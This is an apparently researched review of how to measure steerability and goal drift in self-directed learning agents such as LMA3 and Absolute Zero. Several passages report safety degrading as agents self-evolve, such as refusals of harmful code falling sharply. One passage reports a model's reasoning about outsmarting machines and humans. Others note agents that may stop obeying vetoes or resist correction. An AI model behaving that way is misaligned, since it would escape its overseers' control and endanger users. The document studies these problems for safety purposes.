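# Measuring steerability and goal-distribution drift in open-ended learning agents

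## Agents that set their own goals, and what it means to steer them

An autotelic agent is a learning program that generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the term, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* to describe agents that invent problems and reward themselves for solving them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, but engineers set the task and define the reward. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that instruction-following agents are not autotelic either, however many instructions they understand, because they do not set their own goals.

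Autotelic agents are a type of open-ended agent, which keeps producing new goals or behaviours with no fixed final objective. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if its products keep surprising the observer, yet become easier to predict the more of them the observer has studied.

People build such agents because nobody can list in advance every skill worth learning. The training process, rather than the designer, then determines what the agent practises, and this changes as the agent learns. Anyone who wants the agent to practise something else has to adjust the parts of that process they can control.

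### One turn of the training cycle

In the 2020 survey, a goal for these agents is a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. $z_g$ is a compact representation of the goal, such as an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together), and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards the goal. An agent that invents its own goals must therefore also invent a way to measure success.

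Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an agent called LMA3 and placed it in CookingWorld, a simulated kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. The agent reads text descriptions and issues text commands. Each attempt, or episode, starts afresh and lasts 25 steps. Nobody gives the agent a list of goals.

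The cycle begins with the goal generator, which produces the next goal. In LMA3 this is a language model, ChatGPT, which receives a record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It returns one ambitious goal, broken down into two to four subgoals from that list. One such goal was a meal of fried yellow potato and roasted red apple, laid out on a dining chair. Its subgoals were to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven and put both on the chair.

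A selection rule then settles which goal gets the episode. LMA3's rule is crude. For a start-up phase of 4,000 episodes it draws at random from the goals discovered so far, without using the generator at all, and afterwards it takes whatever the generator proposes. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use a more deliberate rule. Their agent keeps an estimate $C_t(g)$ of its chance of success at each goal, compares it with an older estimate, and samples goals in proportion to the absolute difference:

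$$\text{ALP}(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|$$

ALP stands for absolute learning progress. A goal that the agent has mastered shows no change and mostly drops out of practice, and so does a goal that it cannot begin to learn. A goal that it is forgetting comes back. (Some choices stay random, a share that falls from all of them to a fifth.)

The policy, which turns a situation and a goal into actions, then attempts the goal. LMA3 replays the stored action sequence for each subgoal in turn, sometimes cutting the last sequence short, and fills the remaining steps with random actions, weighted toward rare ones.

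Success detection takes two more calls to the language model. A "relabeler" reads the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whatever goal it was pursuing. A reward function then checks the main goal, the subgoals and the relabeler's list. When Colas and colleagues compared this reward function with human labels on 100 episodes, it missed 9% of true successes and counted 9% of true failures as successes. The agent stores each confirmed goal in memory with the shortest action sequence that achieved it, and the generator's next prompt draws on that memory. One run of 10,000 episodes produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions.

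### Goals proposed, practised and achieved

The goal distribution is the relative frequency of different goals over a period of training. The term is ambiguous unless we specify which goals we count, because the goals the generator proposes, those assigned an episode, and those the detector records can differ considerably.

An invented kitchen agent, which combines LMA3's generator and relabeler with MAGELLAN's selection rule, will serve as an example throughout. Its mechanisms are published, but the figures here are made up. Its owner wants a tidier kitchen and asks the generator for more tidying goals. Tidying rises from 10% to 40% of proposed goals, but only from 8% to 9% of practised goals, because the agent already knows how to put a knife in a drawer and learns nothing from doing it again. Tidying stays at 25% of achieved goals, because the agent keeps putting the knife away in the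 middle of recipes and the relabeler keeps recording it. If the owner instead stops the selection rule from choosing frying goals, no episode will aim at frying, but the relabeler will still record frying onions as an achieved goal in episodes that aimed at a meal.

In LMA3, Colas and colleagues influenced the agent's goals at a single point, the relabeler's prompt. They replaced eleven simple examples with eleven more elaborate ones, such as roasting an onion and a bell pepper and frying carrots. The recorded goals became more diverse and more often combined several actions, although the generator's instructions were unchanged. But recorded goals feed into later proposals, so a change at one point eventually affects the rest of the loop.

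### What steerability and drift mean

Steerability is how much, how quickly and for how long human interventions change the goals an agent pursues. An intervention may be an injected goal, which a person adds to the agent's training, or a veto, which is an instruction not to pursue a particular goal.

Steerability has narrower meanings in work on language models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies a technique that adds a vector to a model's internal activations. It defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit straight line relating the strength of that addition to the model's average tendency to show the desired behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as how strongly a feasible intervention, in that case a short suffix on the prompt, shifts outputs under a fixed scoring method. Both definitions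 cover how far a model that is not learning can be steered, but not how long the effect lasts, which may matter most for an agent that keeps training. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) ran a small language-model agent that set its own tasks, and occasionally told it which tasks to prefer. The agent adjusted sensibly in the next run, but the effect then vanished because the agent had not written the feedback into its long-term memory.

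Goal-distribution drift is the change in an agent's goal distribution over time, measured against a stated reference. Suppose $P_t(g)$ is the share of goal family $g$ (goals with the same meaning, however worded) in a training window around time $t$. Drift is then some distance $D(P_t, P_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when the two distributions match. A drift figure means very little without its reference, because the same agent can have drifted far from its first week but hardly at all from last month.

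Drift and steerability vary separately. The invented agent might drift from soups to baking but still be steerable, returning to soups within fifty episodes of a request. Another agent might show no drift and be hard to steer, cooking the same soups for months despite every request to stop. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of agents with an assigned goal such as maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, similarly warns that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction.

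A record of drift doesn't show whether an agent can be steered. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with identical starting conditions and no task. One of them tried basketball and bowling and ran experiments on throwing blocks, then from the fifteenth hour settled into laying out a different pattern on the ground every hour. That looks like drift on any reasonable measure, but no human intervened in any of the runs, so we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped if asked.

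Competence is distinct from both steerability and the distribution of goals an agent pursues. On 69 goals that Colas and colleagues defined by hand, LMA3 reached a success rate of 0.98, after a final pass in which an exact detector searched its memory for sequences that worked. A conventional agent trained on those same 69 goals reached 1.00. The scores are nearly equal, but the conventional agent never had a goal outside the list, while LMA3 had collected thousands. Differences in competence can also distort a steering test, since an agent that takes up an injected goal but lacks the skill to achieve it has still responded to the person who set it.

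A steerable agent can still have bad goals. An agent that adopts any goal from anyone is maximally steerable, but someone malicious with access to the prompt can steer it too. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* presents this as a dilemma for models with public weights, based on the hypothesis that authorised and unauthorised steering work about equally well.

### Why steering is indirect

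*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which a system can have something like an aim. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. Explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the algorithm. Agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue, if they can themselves learn.

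Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as a case study, treating it for the sake of argument as a project to create beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet it produced intelligent humans. Humans pursue proxies such as food and sex, often in ways that no longer serve reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every departure from evolution's incentive as a fault, and they argue that much of what people value exists because humans stopped following it.

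In conventional training, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended training, the incentive is closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. The owner of the hypothetical kitchen agent wants it to cook a range of meals and clean up without starting a fire, but the algorithm uses absolute learning progress, which has no term for meals or fires.

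Current systems that train a task proposer alongside a solver also have this property. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the solver attempts each proposed task several times. If the fraction of attempts that succeed, $s$, is strictly between 0 and 1, the proposer receives a reward of $1 - s$. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once and 0.125 for a task that it completes seven times. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a recent system of this type, relies on the proposer moving on to longer tasks as the solver improves and old tasks become easy. If a person added "propose more tidying" to such a proposer's prompt, the instruction would conflict with the reward as soon as the solver could tidy reliably.

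Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to a regulator of an economy, who sets rules and conditions but does not choose the products. Their evidence on how well this works is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife and did not solve the problem they were brought in for. Four years later, Hughes and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem how to direct such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness.

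The level of agent incentives matters more for some agents than for others. LMA3 has hardly any incentives, since its policy is a dictionary of action sequences. A large trained network may well acquire some, and a person can't directly control them by editing the selection rule.

### Why one safety test does not settle the matter

A developer could test an agent once, before release, and treat the result as final. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, state the condition under which this goes wrong. Let $A_{t'}$ be an artifact that the system produces at a future time $t'$ (in the kitchen, a new skill or recipe), $h(A_{t'}) \geq 0$ the harm it does, and $M_t$ an observer's predictive model after seeing everything up to time $t$. The estimated risk of the artifact is its expected harm given that model:

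$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

The artifact counts as acceptably safe if this does not exceed a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time when

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

In words, one artifact has an estimated risk within the limit, and a later artifact has an estimated risk above it. Suppose an inspector approves the hypothetical agent when it can chop and boil. Five thousand episodes later, the agent combines its skills into a recipe that leaves hot oil unattended while it fetches parsley. The approval was correct for the skills the agent had at the time, but it didn't establish that the later recipe would be safe.

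Both risks in the formula carry the subscript $t$, so the observer's knowledge stays fixed while the artifacts change. Under a strict reading of the formula, an inspector who had thought to ask about the oil could have seen the danger on the first day. The situation is probably worse in practice, because the inspector has usually never imagined the later recipe and can't sensibly estimate its risk.

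Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that the failure this condition defines does occur. They ran Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them, for 200 training steps. Every ten steps they measured how often the model responded safely to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate trended downwards through the run, so a pass at step 10 would have been weak evidence of safety at step 200. Safety can also decline without weight changes. A coding agent that only accumulated written strategies over three rounds went from refusing 99.4% of requests for harmful code to refusing 54.4%.

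*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) helps to isolate the cause by comparing each self-modifying agent with a copy that could not modify itself, using the same later tasks for both. For all three language models tested, there were tasks on which the self-modifying agent violated a safety rule and the copy did not. Because the procedure searches for such tasks, the result shows that these failures exist but not how often they occur. The agents also took their tasks from users, so extending the result to autotelic agents is an inference, though a fairly small one. Steerability could presumably lapse in the same way, so an agent that obeyed a veto at episode 1,000 may not obey one at episode 10,000.

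### Three candidate measures

There is no accepted standard measure of how steerable these agents are or how much their goals drift. Nachkov and colleagues describe evaluating agents that generate their own tasks as an open challenge, and Sheth and colleagues ask for safety benchmarks that change along with the system being tested. Three families of measurement look workable, but many of their methods come from other fields and still need to be tested on autotelic agents.

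The agent's response to interventions is the most direct measure. A person injects a goal or issues a veto, and the experimenter compares the goals the agent then pursues with those in a control branch, a copy of the run from the same checkpoint that receives no intervention. The control is needed because runs diverge even without intervention, as the thirteen island runs did. Ecoffet and colleagues had already suggested forking runs to see how far they diverge by chance alone.

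The share of endorsed training is the fraction of practice that goes to goals people approve under a stated rule. It can be high even in an agent that nobody can redirect. Distributional drift, the distance $D(P_t, P_{\text{ref}})$, is the easiest of the three to compute because it requires only a log of goals and a way to group them, with no intervention or human approval. Drift cannot by itself distinguish an agent that moved on from soup because it mastered soup from one that moved on to something its owner would forbid.

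## What open-ended learning experiments already record

Most experiments on autotelic agents were designed only to test whether an agent could invent varied goals and learn to reach them. But some of their records come close to the data needed to measure steering or drift.

### LMA3's goals

The record of goals from LMA3, the text-based kitchen agent from 2023, is unusually full. Colas and colleagues ran LMA3, three cut-down versions of it, and a conventional agent for comparison, each with five random seeds (five runs that differ only in their chance events).

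Colas and colleagues wrote the 69 test goals by applying each type of action, such as slicing, roasting or opening, to each suitable object, and adding the recipe from the kitchen's cookbook. They call the test a minimal requirement, which seems right. LMA3's near-perfect score shows that the agent had learned the obvious uses of the kitchen, but not how much training went to them.

The figure of about 9,000 distinct goals per run is a count of distinct descriptions, so "cut the apple" and "slice an apple" would count as two goals even though they mean the same thing. The relabeler also ran at a setting that makes a language model vary its wording. The number of goal families must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

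To measure diversity, Colas and colleagues borrowed Hill numbers from ecology, where they describe how many species live in a habitat and how evenly. Here the "species" is the stem of the first word in a goal's description, so cutting an apple and cutting parsley both belong to "cut". If $p_s$ is the fraction of discovered goals with stem $s$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D^q = \left(\sum_{s} p_s^q\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

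At $q = 0$ the formula gives the number of stems. It is undefined at $q = 1$, but as $q$ approaches 1 it approaches $\exp(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s)$, the exponential of Shannon's entropy. This is the number of equally common stems that would be as hard to predict. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to common stems.

Suppose that 70% of the invented kitchen agent's goals begin with "cook" and 10% each with "cut", "open" and "tidy". Then $D^0 = 4$ and $D^1 \approx 2.6$. A month later, "tidy" has 70% and "cook" has 10%. Both Hill numbers are unchanged, although 60 percentage points have moved from cooking to tidying. Hill numbers don't depend on which stem has which share, so they can't replace a measure of drift.

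These counts also have the same faults as the stems they rely on. Colas and colleagues point out that "grab" and "pick up" are counted separately, while one stem can cover quite different behaviours. Each description also counts only once, whether the agent achieved it once or a thousand times, so the resulting curves describe the range of the agent's goals rather than their distribution.

Two further measures compare runs. A goal is "unique" if only one run discovered it, across all conditions. For each run, Colas and colleagues report the number of unique goals and their share of all the goals that run discovered. They also embed every goal from every run and measure the distance from each unique goal to its nearest neighbour. The full version of LMA3 found more unique goals than the cut-down versions, both in number and as a share, and those goals lay further from other goals. The distance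 is a useful check on the raw count because the embedding puts rewordings of the same goal close together.

All of this depends on the success detector, which has a 9% error rate in each direction. The human-labelled episodes included 56 successes and 44 failures, so each rate is based on only four or five mistakes, and the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Even at 9%, false successes can outnumber real ones when a goal is rare. If the detector checks 1,000 episodes for a goal the agent reached in ten, it will record about 98 successes, of which 89 will be false. Few goals will be that rare in practice, since the detector mostly checks goals that the agent was attempting or that the relabeler had just named. Still, anyone searching such a log for the first appearance of an unwanted goal should expect false alarms.

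### Human advice as an early steering experiment

One cut-down version of LMA3 differed from the full agent only in that its relabeler's prompt used simple examples instead of the more elaborate ones, which Colas and colleagues call human advice. Both prompts contained the same sample episodes, but the full agent's prompt described them with goals such as using the oven for the second time or finding out whether the key holder had anything on it. The sample reasoning before the descriptions also differed.

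The advised agents discovered more distinct goals and more stems, and the gap lasted to the end of training. Switching on the goal generator at episode 4,000 raised diversity only slightly by comparison. The generator's goals were rather alike, and nearly all were some kind of recipe. Colas and colleagues measured abstraction by the proportion of goals with words such as "and", "two" or "three", and the proportion that named a category such as "ingredient" or "container" instead of an object. Both proportions rose, though the effect on category words was small.

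A few lines of human text, added at the step where the agent's achievements are named, shifted the contents of a log of thousands of goals. This is good evidence that the text influenced what ended up in the agent's memory, since the comparison had a proper baseline of five runs without advice.

It is weaker evidence that the agent behaved differently. The new sample descriptions contain words that the abstraction measure counts, including "and", "three", "ingredient" and "containers". A relabeler that has read them will probably describe the same episode in more abstract terms. The agent's behaviour is also likely to change somewhat, since recorded goals feed into later ones, but the published figures don't separate the two effects. Running both relabelers over the same stored episodes would separate them, because any difference between advised and unadvised agents under a single relabeler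 must come from what the agents did.

Advice barely changed the agents' competence. Advised agents scored 0.98 on the 69 test goals, and unadvised agents scored 0.99. Only two advised runs and three unadvised runs succeeded at the cookbook recipe.

The experiment measures only one part of steerability as defined here, which is how far an intervention changes the recorded goals. The advice was in place from the first episode, so the experiment can't show how quickly goals change after an intervention. The advice also stayed in place until the last episode, so we don't know whether its effect would have lasted after it was removed. Finally, it asked for a style of goal rather than a particular goal, so for an owner who wants more tidying or no frying, the experiment shows only that the relabeler's prompt is a promising place to try.

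### Agents with a scripted teacher

LMA3 extends an earlier agent called IMAGINE. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) placed IMAGINE in a two-dimensional playground, where it could grasp objects and grow animals and plants by bringing them food or water. After each episode, a "social partner", a script that stands in for a human caregiver, describes what the agent achieved, and the descriptions become goals. The agent also invents goals by swapping words. From "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree" it can derive "grow green tree". Swapping words can also produce impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp".

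The paper tracks how many goals the agent knows as training proceeds. Every 600 episodes it also counts "interesting interactions", such as bringing water to the furniture, whether or not the agent was aiming at them. It estimates success from 30 episodes per goal, usually over ten seeds.

The paper doesn't count practice directly, but its sampling rule allows a rough estimate. Once the agent has discovered everything the partner can describe, its word swaps yield 136 invented goals, of which 56 are achievable. If the generator draws half its goals from the invented list, as the paper seems to describe, nearly 30% of episodes then aim at impossible goals, which a log of achieved goals would omit.

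IMAGINE also came closer than LMA3 to a mid-run intervention. In one comparison, Colas and colleagues made the partner available in only 10% of episodes. The baseline agents had the partner throughout but couldn't invent goals. On goals the partner never described, the agents with limited feedback did about as well as the baseline when those episodes were scattered through training. They did significantly better than the baseline when the same amount of feedback came at the very start and the partner was then withdrawn. The benefit of the feedback clearly lasted after the partner was gone. But the comparison used success rates, so it shows that the agents kept their skill, not whether they kept choosing the goals the partner cared about.

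Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) also used a scripted peer in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which is set in a text simulation called ScienceWorld. They chose 14 goals that build up to freezing and boiling water, and varied what the peer told the agent. When the peer reported only achievements from this list, agents scored 71.9 on average. When it reported everything, the agent collected around 50,000 goals, mostly trivial arrangements of containers inside other containers, and scored zero in runs that the researchers stopped halfway. The agent had useful experience in memory but hardly ever replayed it, so the excess feedback steered it away from the 14 goals.

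Another of their conditions resembles goal injection, except that the agent drew its goals at random from a list instead of setting them itself. The list contained the usual 14 goals and 100 nonsense ones, each made of "a substance called" and an invented word, so about 88% of its episodes must have aimed at substances that don't exist. The agent scored 67.7, which is not significantly different from 71.9. Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that even impossible goals can produce useful exploration, provided that they make the agent's behaviour diverse and the feedback is good. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer goals from performance, because the competence score hardly differed even though most of the practised goals were nonsense.

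The same paper contains a table that researchers could copy in drift studies. Teodorescu and colleagues let a random agent act for 800,000 steps and counted what it achieved. It opened the freezer and found it empty 4,975 times, turned on the sink 4,118 times, came across water 473 times and got water into a running sink 68 times. It never reached the other ten goals. These counts show the mix of goals that an agent without preferences achieves in the kitchen.

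Results also varied widely between seeds. On the hardest goals, the standard agent averaged 50.5 with a standard deviation of 47.5, because a run that happens to reach an easy goal early gets a lasting advantage. We would therefore learn almost nothing about an intervention by comparing one run with it to one run without it.

### Language models that write their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for training a language model on tasks it proposes itself. Shao and colleagues used this method in their safety test. The tasks are puzzles about short Python programs. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers, and the proposer is rewarded as usual for puzzles that are hard but solvable.

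Zhao and colleagues store every valid puzzle in a buffer, whether or not it earned a reward. During training, they log two scores for program complexity and two for diversity. One diversity score is the number of edits that separate a new program's syntax tree from those of the reference programs. The other is $1 - p(\text{answer})$, where $p(\text{answer})$ is the answer's frequency among all past answers. Complexity and diversity both tended to rise, although neither was part of the reward.

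The three types of puzzle get equal shares of each training batch, so the mix of types can't drift, but the subject matter can. The model wrote puzzles about string manipulation, dynamic programming and the areas of triangles, and a shift from one subject to another could leave all four scores unchanged. The output that worried Zhao and colleagues most would not have shown up in the scores either. In the middle of its reasoning, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B wrote about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

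The system's only human veto is a list of 15 forbidden Python modules and functions. The proposer's instructions include the list, and a filter discards any program that breaks it. Because every stored puzzle has passed this filter, only the discarded programs could show whether the model learned to stop proposing forbidden ones. In one printed example, the model writes that it will avoid random numbers and dates, which suggests that the instruction had some effect.

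Diversity gets so much attention in this work because a model that draws on its own most probable outputs comes to favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rarer, more demanding ones, as *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes. R-Zero and Agent0 counter this by penalising repetition, according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026). The penalty makes diversity a training target, so a high diversity score in these two systems is weaker evidence of anything else than it is in Absolute Zero.

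Some of these systems give people direct control over the mix of tasks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) confines the proposer to a topic such as arithmetic. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools and lets the user set weights over task specifications, which cover the domain, the type of context, the number of available tools and the number of tool calls. At every training step, the system draws specifications from these weights and inserts them into the generator's prompt. The weights are a numerical record of the mix the user asked for, so they would make an excellent reference distribution. The distance between them and the distribution of tasks the model actually wrote would measure drift from the user's chosen mix.

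Other systems keep something like a goal log because they need it to run. *GenericAgent* (2026) sorts its skills into categories with a usage count for each skill, plans its next tasks from those counts, and writes a report with machine-readable tags after every task it sets itself. Each task list must span at least four categories, which ensures some diversity. SPADE, another system that *Learning What to Practice* covers, stores each past environment with its skill tags and scores. Because usage counts are running totals, researchers have to save copies at intervals, or date the reports, to find out when a category grew.

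### The records side by side

The table compares the four systems with the fullest published detail.

| System | Goals logged | Time stamps | Diversity | Competence | Human interventions | Human endorsement | Public logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | Achieved goals, as text | By episode | Distinct goals, Hill numbers, unique goals, embedding distance | 69 test goals; samples of discovered goals | Advice in the relabeler's prompt, all through the run | None; people labelled success only | Code promised |
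| IMAGINE | Known goals; interactions performed | Every 600 episodes for interactions | Coverage of held-out goals; interaction counts | Success over 30 episodes per goal | Scripted partner, present throughout, occasionally or only early | None; a script picks what to describe | Code |
| ScienceWorld agents | Discovered goals; a random agent's achievements | Repeated evaluations | Number of goals only | Success on 14 goals | Scripted feedback; 100 nonsense goals | None; a script holds the list of relevant goals | Code |
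| Absolute Zero | Valid proposed tasks | By training step | Syntax-tree distance, rarity of answers | Solve rates and outside benchmarks | Fixed ban on 15 modules and functions | None | Code, models and logs |

All four studies in the table record competence. Most also record novelty, though the ScienceWorld study has only a raw count of goals. None records endorsement. LMA3's human labellers judged whether the agent had reached a goal, but nobody asked them whether the goal was worth reaching.

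Interventions are more common than expected, appearing in every row of the table, but they make poor steering data. Most were settings that held for a whole run. In IMAGINE and ScienceWorld, scripts delivered the interventions. The outcome was usually a success rate, and only the LMA3 study reported in any detail how the goals changed. Live human feedback occurs elsewhere, as in the agent that Nachkov and colleagues built.

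Four systems are a small sample, and the first three share a co-author, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, so similarities in what they record are not independent evidence. Some better-known systems seem to record similar things, judging by their mechanisms. Voyager, as Cloos and colleagues describe it, explores the game Minecraft and stores verified pieces of code as skills for later use. This library records achieved goals but not failed ones. MAGELLAN needs an old and a new estimate of success for each goal, so it produces a history of competence as a by-product. POET, which generates new environments for its agents, is associated with a count of novel environments solved. This count combines novelty with competence, and because it can only go up, it can't show an agent abandoning one kind of challenge for another. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model judges which tasks are interesting, come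 closest to measuring endorsement, because people can compare the model's judgements with their own.

### What could still be computed from these logs

An analyst could measure drift from LMA3's list of achieved goals, dated by episode, by grouping the descriptions into goal families and comparing, say, the first thousand episodes with the last thousand. The analyst could also use the advice comparison to estimate the size of the steering effect, by comparing the distance between the goal distributions of advised and unadvised runs with the distance between runs that received the same treatment. Raters could already mark which of the listed goals they endorse, but calculating the share of training spent on endorsed goals would also require a record of the goal assigned to each episode.

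Drift in practised goals would be easy to calculate for IMAGINE and the standard ScienceWorld agent, but not very interesting, because both pick goals at random from their lists and the distribution changes only as the lists grow. The most successful ScienceWorld agent is a better candidate for studying drift because it favours goals at which it succeeds about half the time, so the goals it practises change as it learns. A record of its success rate on each goal would be enough to reconstruct the expected mix of goals at any point.

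Absolute Zero is the best source for studying drift, because its tasks have an order and Zhao and colleagues released their logs. A judge could sort the puzzles by subject and compare early training with late. If the logs also include the rejected programs, they would show how quickly the model stopped using forbidden modules, which is about as close to a veto test as any of these records comes. An analyst couldn't tell how much of the decline was due to the ban, because there is no unfiltered run for comparison. Someone could use the released code to train a copy without the ban.

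## Setting up the run: what to log and what to compare it with

A new run can fill the gaps in existing logs by recording a line of text per goal, which takes very few resources compared with training. The comparison takes far more, but we need it because a change in an agent's goals is hard to interpret without knowing what the goals would have been otherwise.

### The goal record

Goal records have no standard format, so the fields below are based on the measurements the record has to support. The record needs one row for every attempt and one for every proposal the agent never attempted.

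| Field | What to write down | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact text, before any grouping | Sorting goals into families, or re-sorting them when the first grouping turns out badly |
| Time | Episode number and date | All drift measures; how fast the agent responds to a request |
| Source | The agent, or which person | Telling whether an injected goal persists by itself or because someone keeps adding it |
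| Parent goals | Earlier goals the new one builds on | Finding the descendants of an injected or vetoed goal |
| Selection probability | The goal's chance of being chosen at that moment | Telling a goal the agent has dropped from one it hasn't happened to draw; weighting samples for labelling |
| Attempts | Which try this is | The endorsed share of practice, counted in episodes |
| Environment steps | Actions taken | The same share, counted in time spent |
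| Gradient updates | Learning steps that used this attempt's data | The same share, counted in learning |
| Outcome | Success or failure, other goals achieved, version of the success detector | Telling a goal the agent ignores from one it tries and fails; drift in achieved goals |
| Intervention in force | What it was, when it began and ended | All steerability measures |

The three measures of effort can give very different results. Suppose the invented kitchen agent spends half its episodes on frying, which takes 25 steps, and half on tidying, which takes five. Frying then accounts for 50% of the attempts but 83% of the steps. Its share of gradient updates can be different again, because many agents learn from stored episodes and may keep learning from frying long after they last attempted it.

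Selection probability is the field people are most likely to leave out of the log. A goal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection per episode has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 episodes, so its absence is weak evidence that the agent has given it up. MAGELLAN's selection rule already computes these probabilities. When a language model proposes the goal and the agent takes it, as in LMA3, an experimenter could estimate the probabilities by running the same prompt many times.

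Digital evolution platforms, which breed self-copying programs, offer a good precedent for logging parent goals. They typically record ancestry while the simulation runs, according to *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis* (2025). *Phylotrack* (2024) describes software libraries that export these family trees in a standard format, so analysts can reload them later and compute new statistics. Some researchers save space by deleting branches that have died out, but Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) note in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* that this works best when each offspring has a single parent. LMA3's goals have two to four subgoals each, so keeping the whole tree seems safer.

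The intervention field should also include unplanned changes. For example, a provider might update the language model behind the goal generator halfway through a run. If the update isn't logged, its effects could easily look like drift.

### What to measure drift against

The simplest distance between two goal distributions is total variation distance, which Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, use to measure change in streams of data. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over goal families $g$, it is

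$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} |P(g) - Q(g)|$$

The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no family in common. It is the share of practice that would have to move between families to turn one mix into the other. If soup falls from 50% to 40%, tidying rises from 20% to 30% and baking stays at 30%, the distance is 0.10. Unlike some other distances, this one doesn't treat related goals as closer together.

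Webb and colleagues warn that total variation distance approaches 1 in data with many attributes, because small differences accumulate. Counting raw goal descriptions causes a similar problem. Few exact wordings recur, so the distance between two weeks of identical cooking could be close to 1. We therefore sum over families of goals instead of individual descriptions.

Short windows also inflate the distance. With twenty equally common families and independent draws, two windows of 500 episodes from an unchanged agent will differ by about 0.11 through sampling alone. With 10,000 episodes in each window, the difference falls to about 0.025.

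The reference matters at least as much as the distance measure. Work on concept drift, meaning change in the process that generates a stream of data, uses several kinds of reference. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe detectors whose reference window stays fixed, grows as data arrives, or slides forward over time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses a fixed reference on one dataset and a moving one on another. For an autotelic agent, the obvious candidates are its own early goals, a set of goals that people wrote, and a moving window of its recent goals.

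A later checkpoint is often a better fixed reference than an agent's first few thousand episodes. Early goals make a stable reference that shows slow change clearly, but they are a beginner's goals, so ordinary learning also produces a large distance, as when an agent progresses from opening and closing the fridge to cooking. Once the agent has stopped practising every early goal family, the distance stays at its maximum of 1, whether the new goals are harmless, like baking, or harmful, like arson. And if the early goals were bad, a drift score of zero means the agent is still practising bad goals.

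Comparing the agent's goals with a human-written set measures how far the agent is from what people wanted. An agent can be 0.6 away from such a set without having drifted, because it started at that distance. The people who write the set have to supply proportions as well as goals, as users of Tool-R0 do when they set weights over types of task. The comparison also misses changes among goals they didn't foresee. Most of the thousands of goals LMA3 discovered didn't match any of its 69 hand-written test goals. An analyst would have to put them in an "other" category, where one strange goal could replace another without changing the score.

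A moving window compares each stretch of training with the one just before it, so it catches sudden changes well but can miss slow ones. Suppose the kitchen agent shifts one percentage point of its practice from soup to baking every thousand episodes. Adjacent thousand-episode windows differ by only 0.01, which is well below the sampling noise, yet after 50,000 episodes half of all practice has moved from soup to baking. Ecologists call a similar problem in humans shifting baseline syndrome, in which people come to accept a degraded environment as normal. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies and found it across many kinds of environmental change.

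Changing the window's length solves some of these problems but causes others. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that small windows may miss gradual change and large ones may miss rapid change. Cycles can also go undetected. Webb and colleagues analysed flight records in which the mix of flights changed substantially from day to day, but the first two weeks were almost identical. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows more generally that a detector that compares two sliding windows will miss a cycle exactly as long as its window. If an agent alternates between 500 episodes of baking and 500 of making soup, a detector with 1,000-episode windows would find no change.

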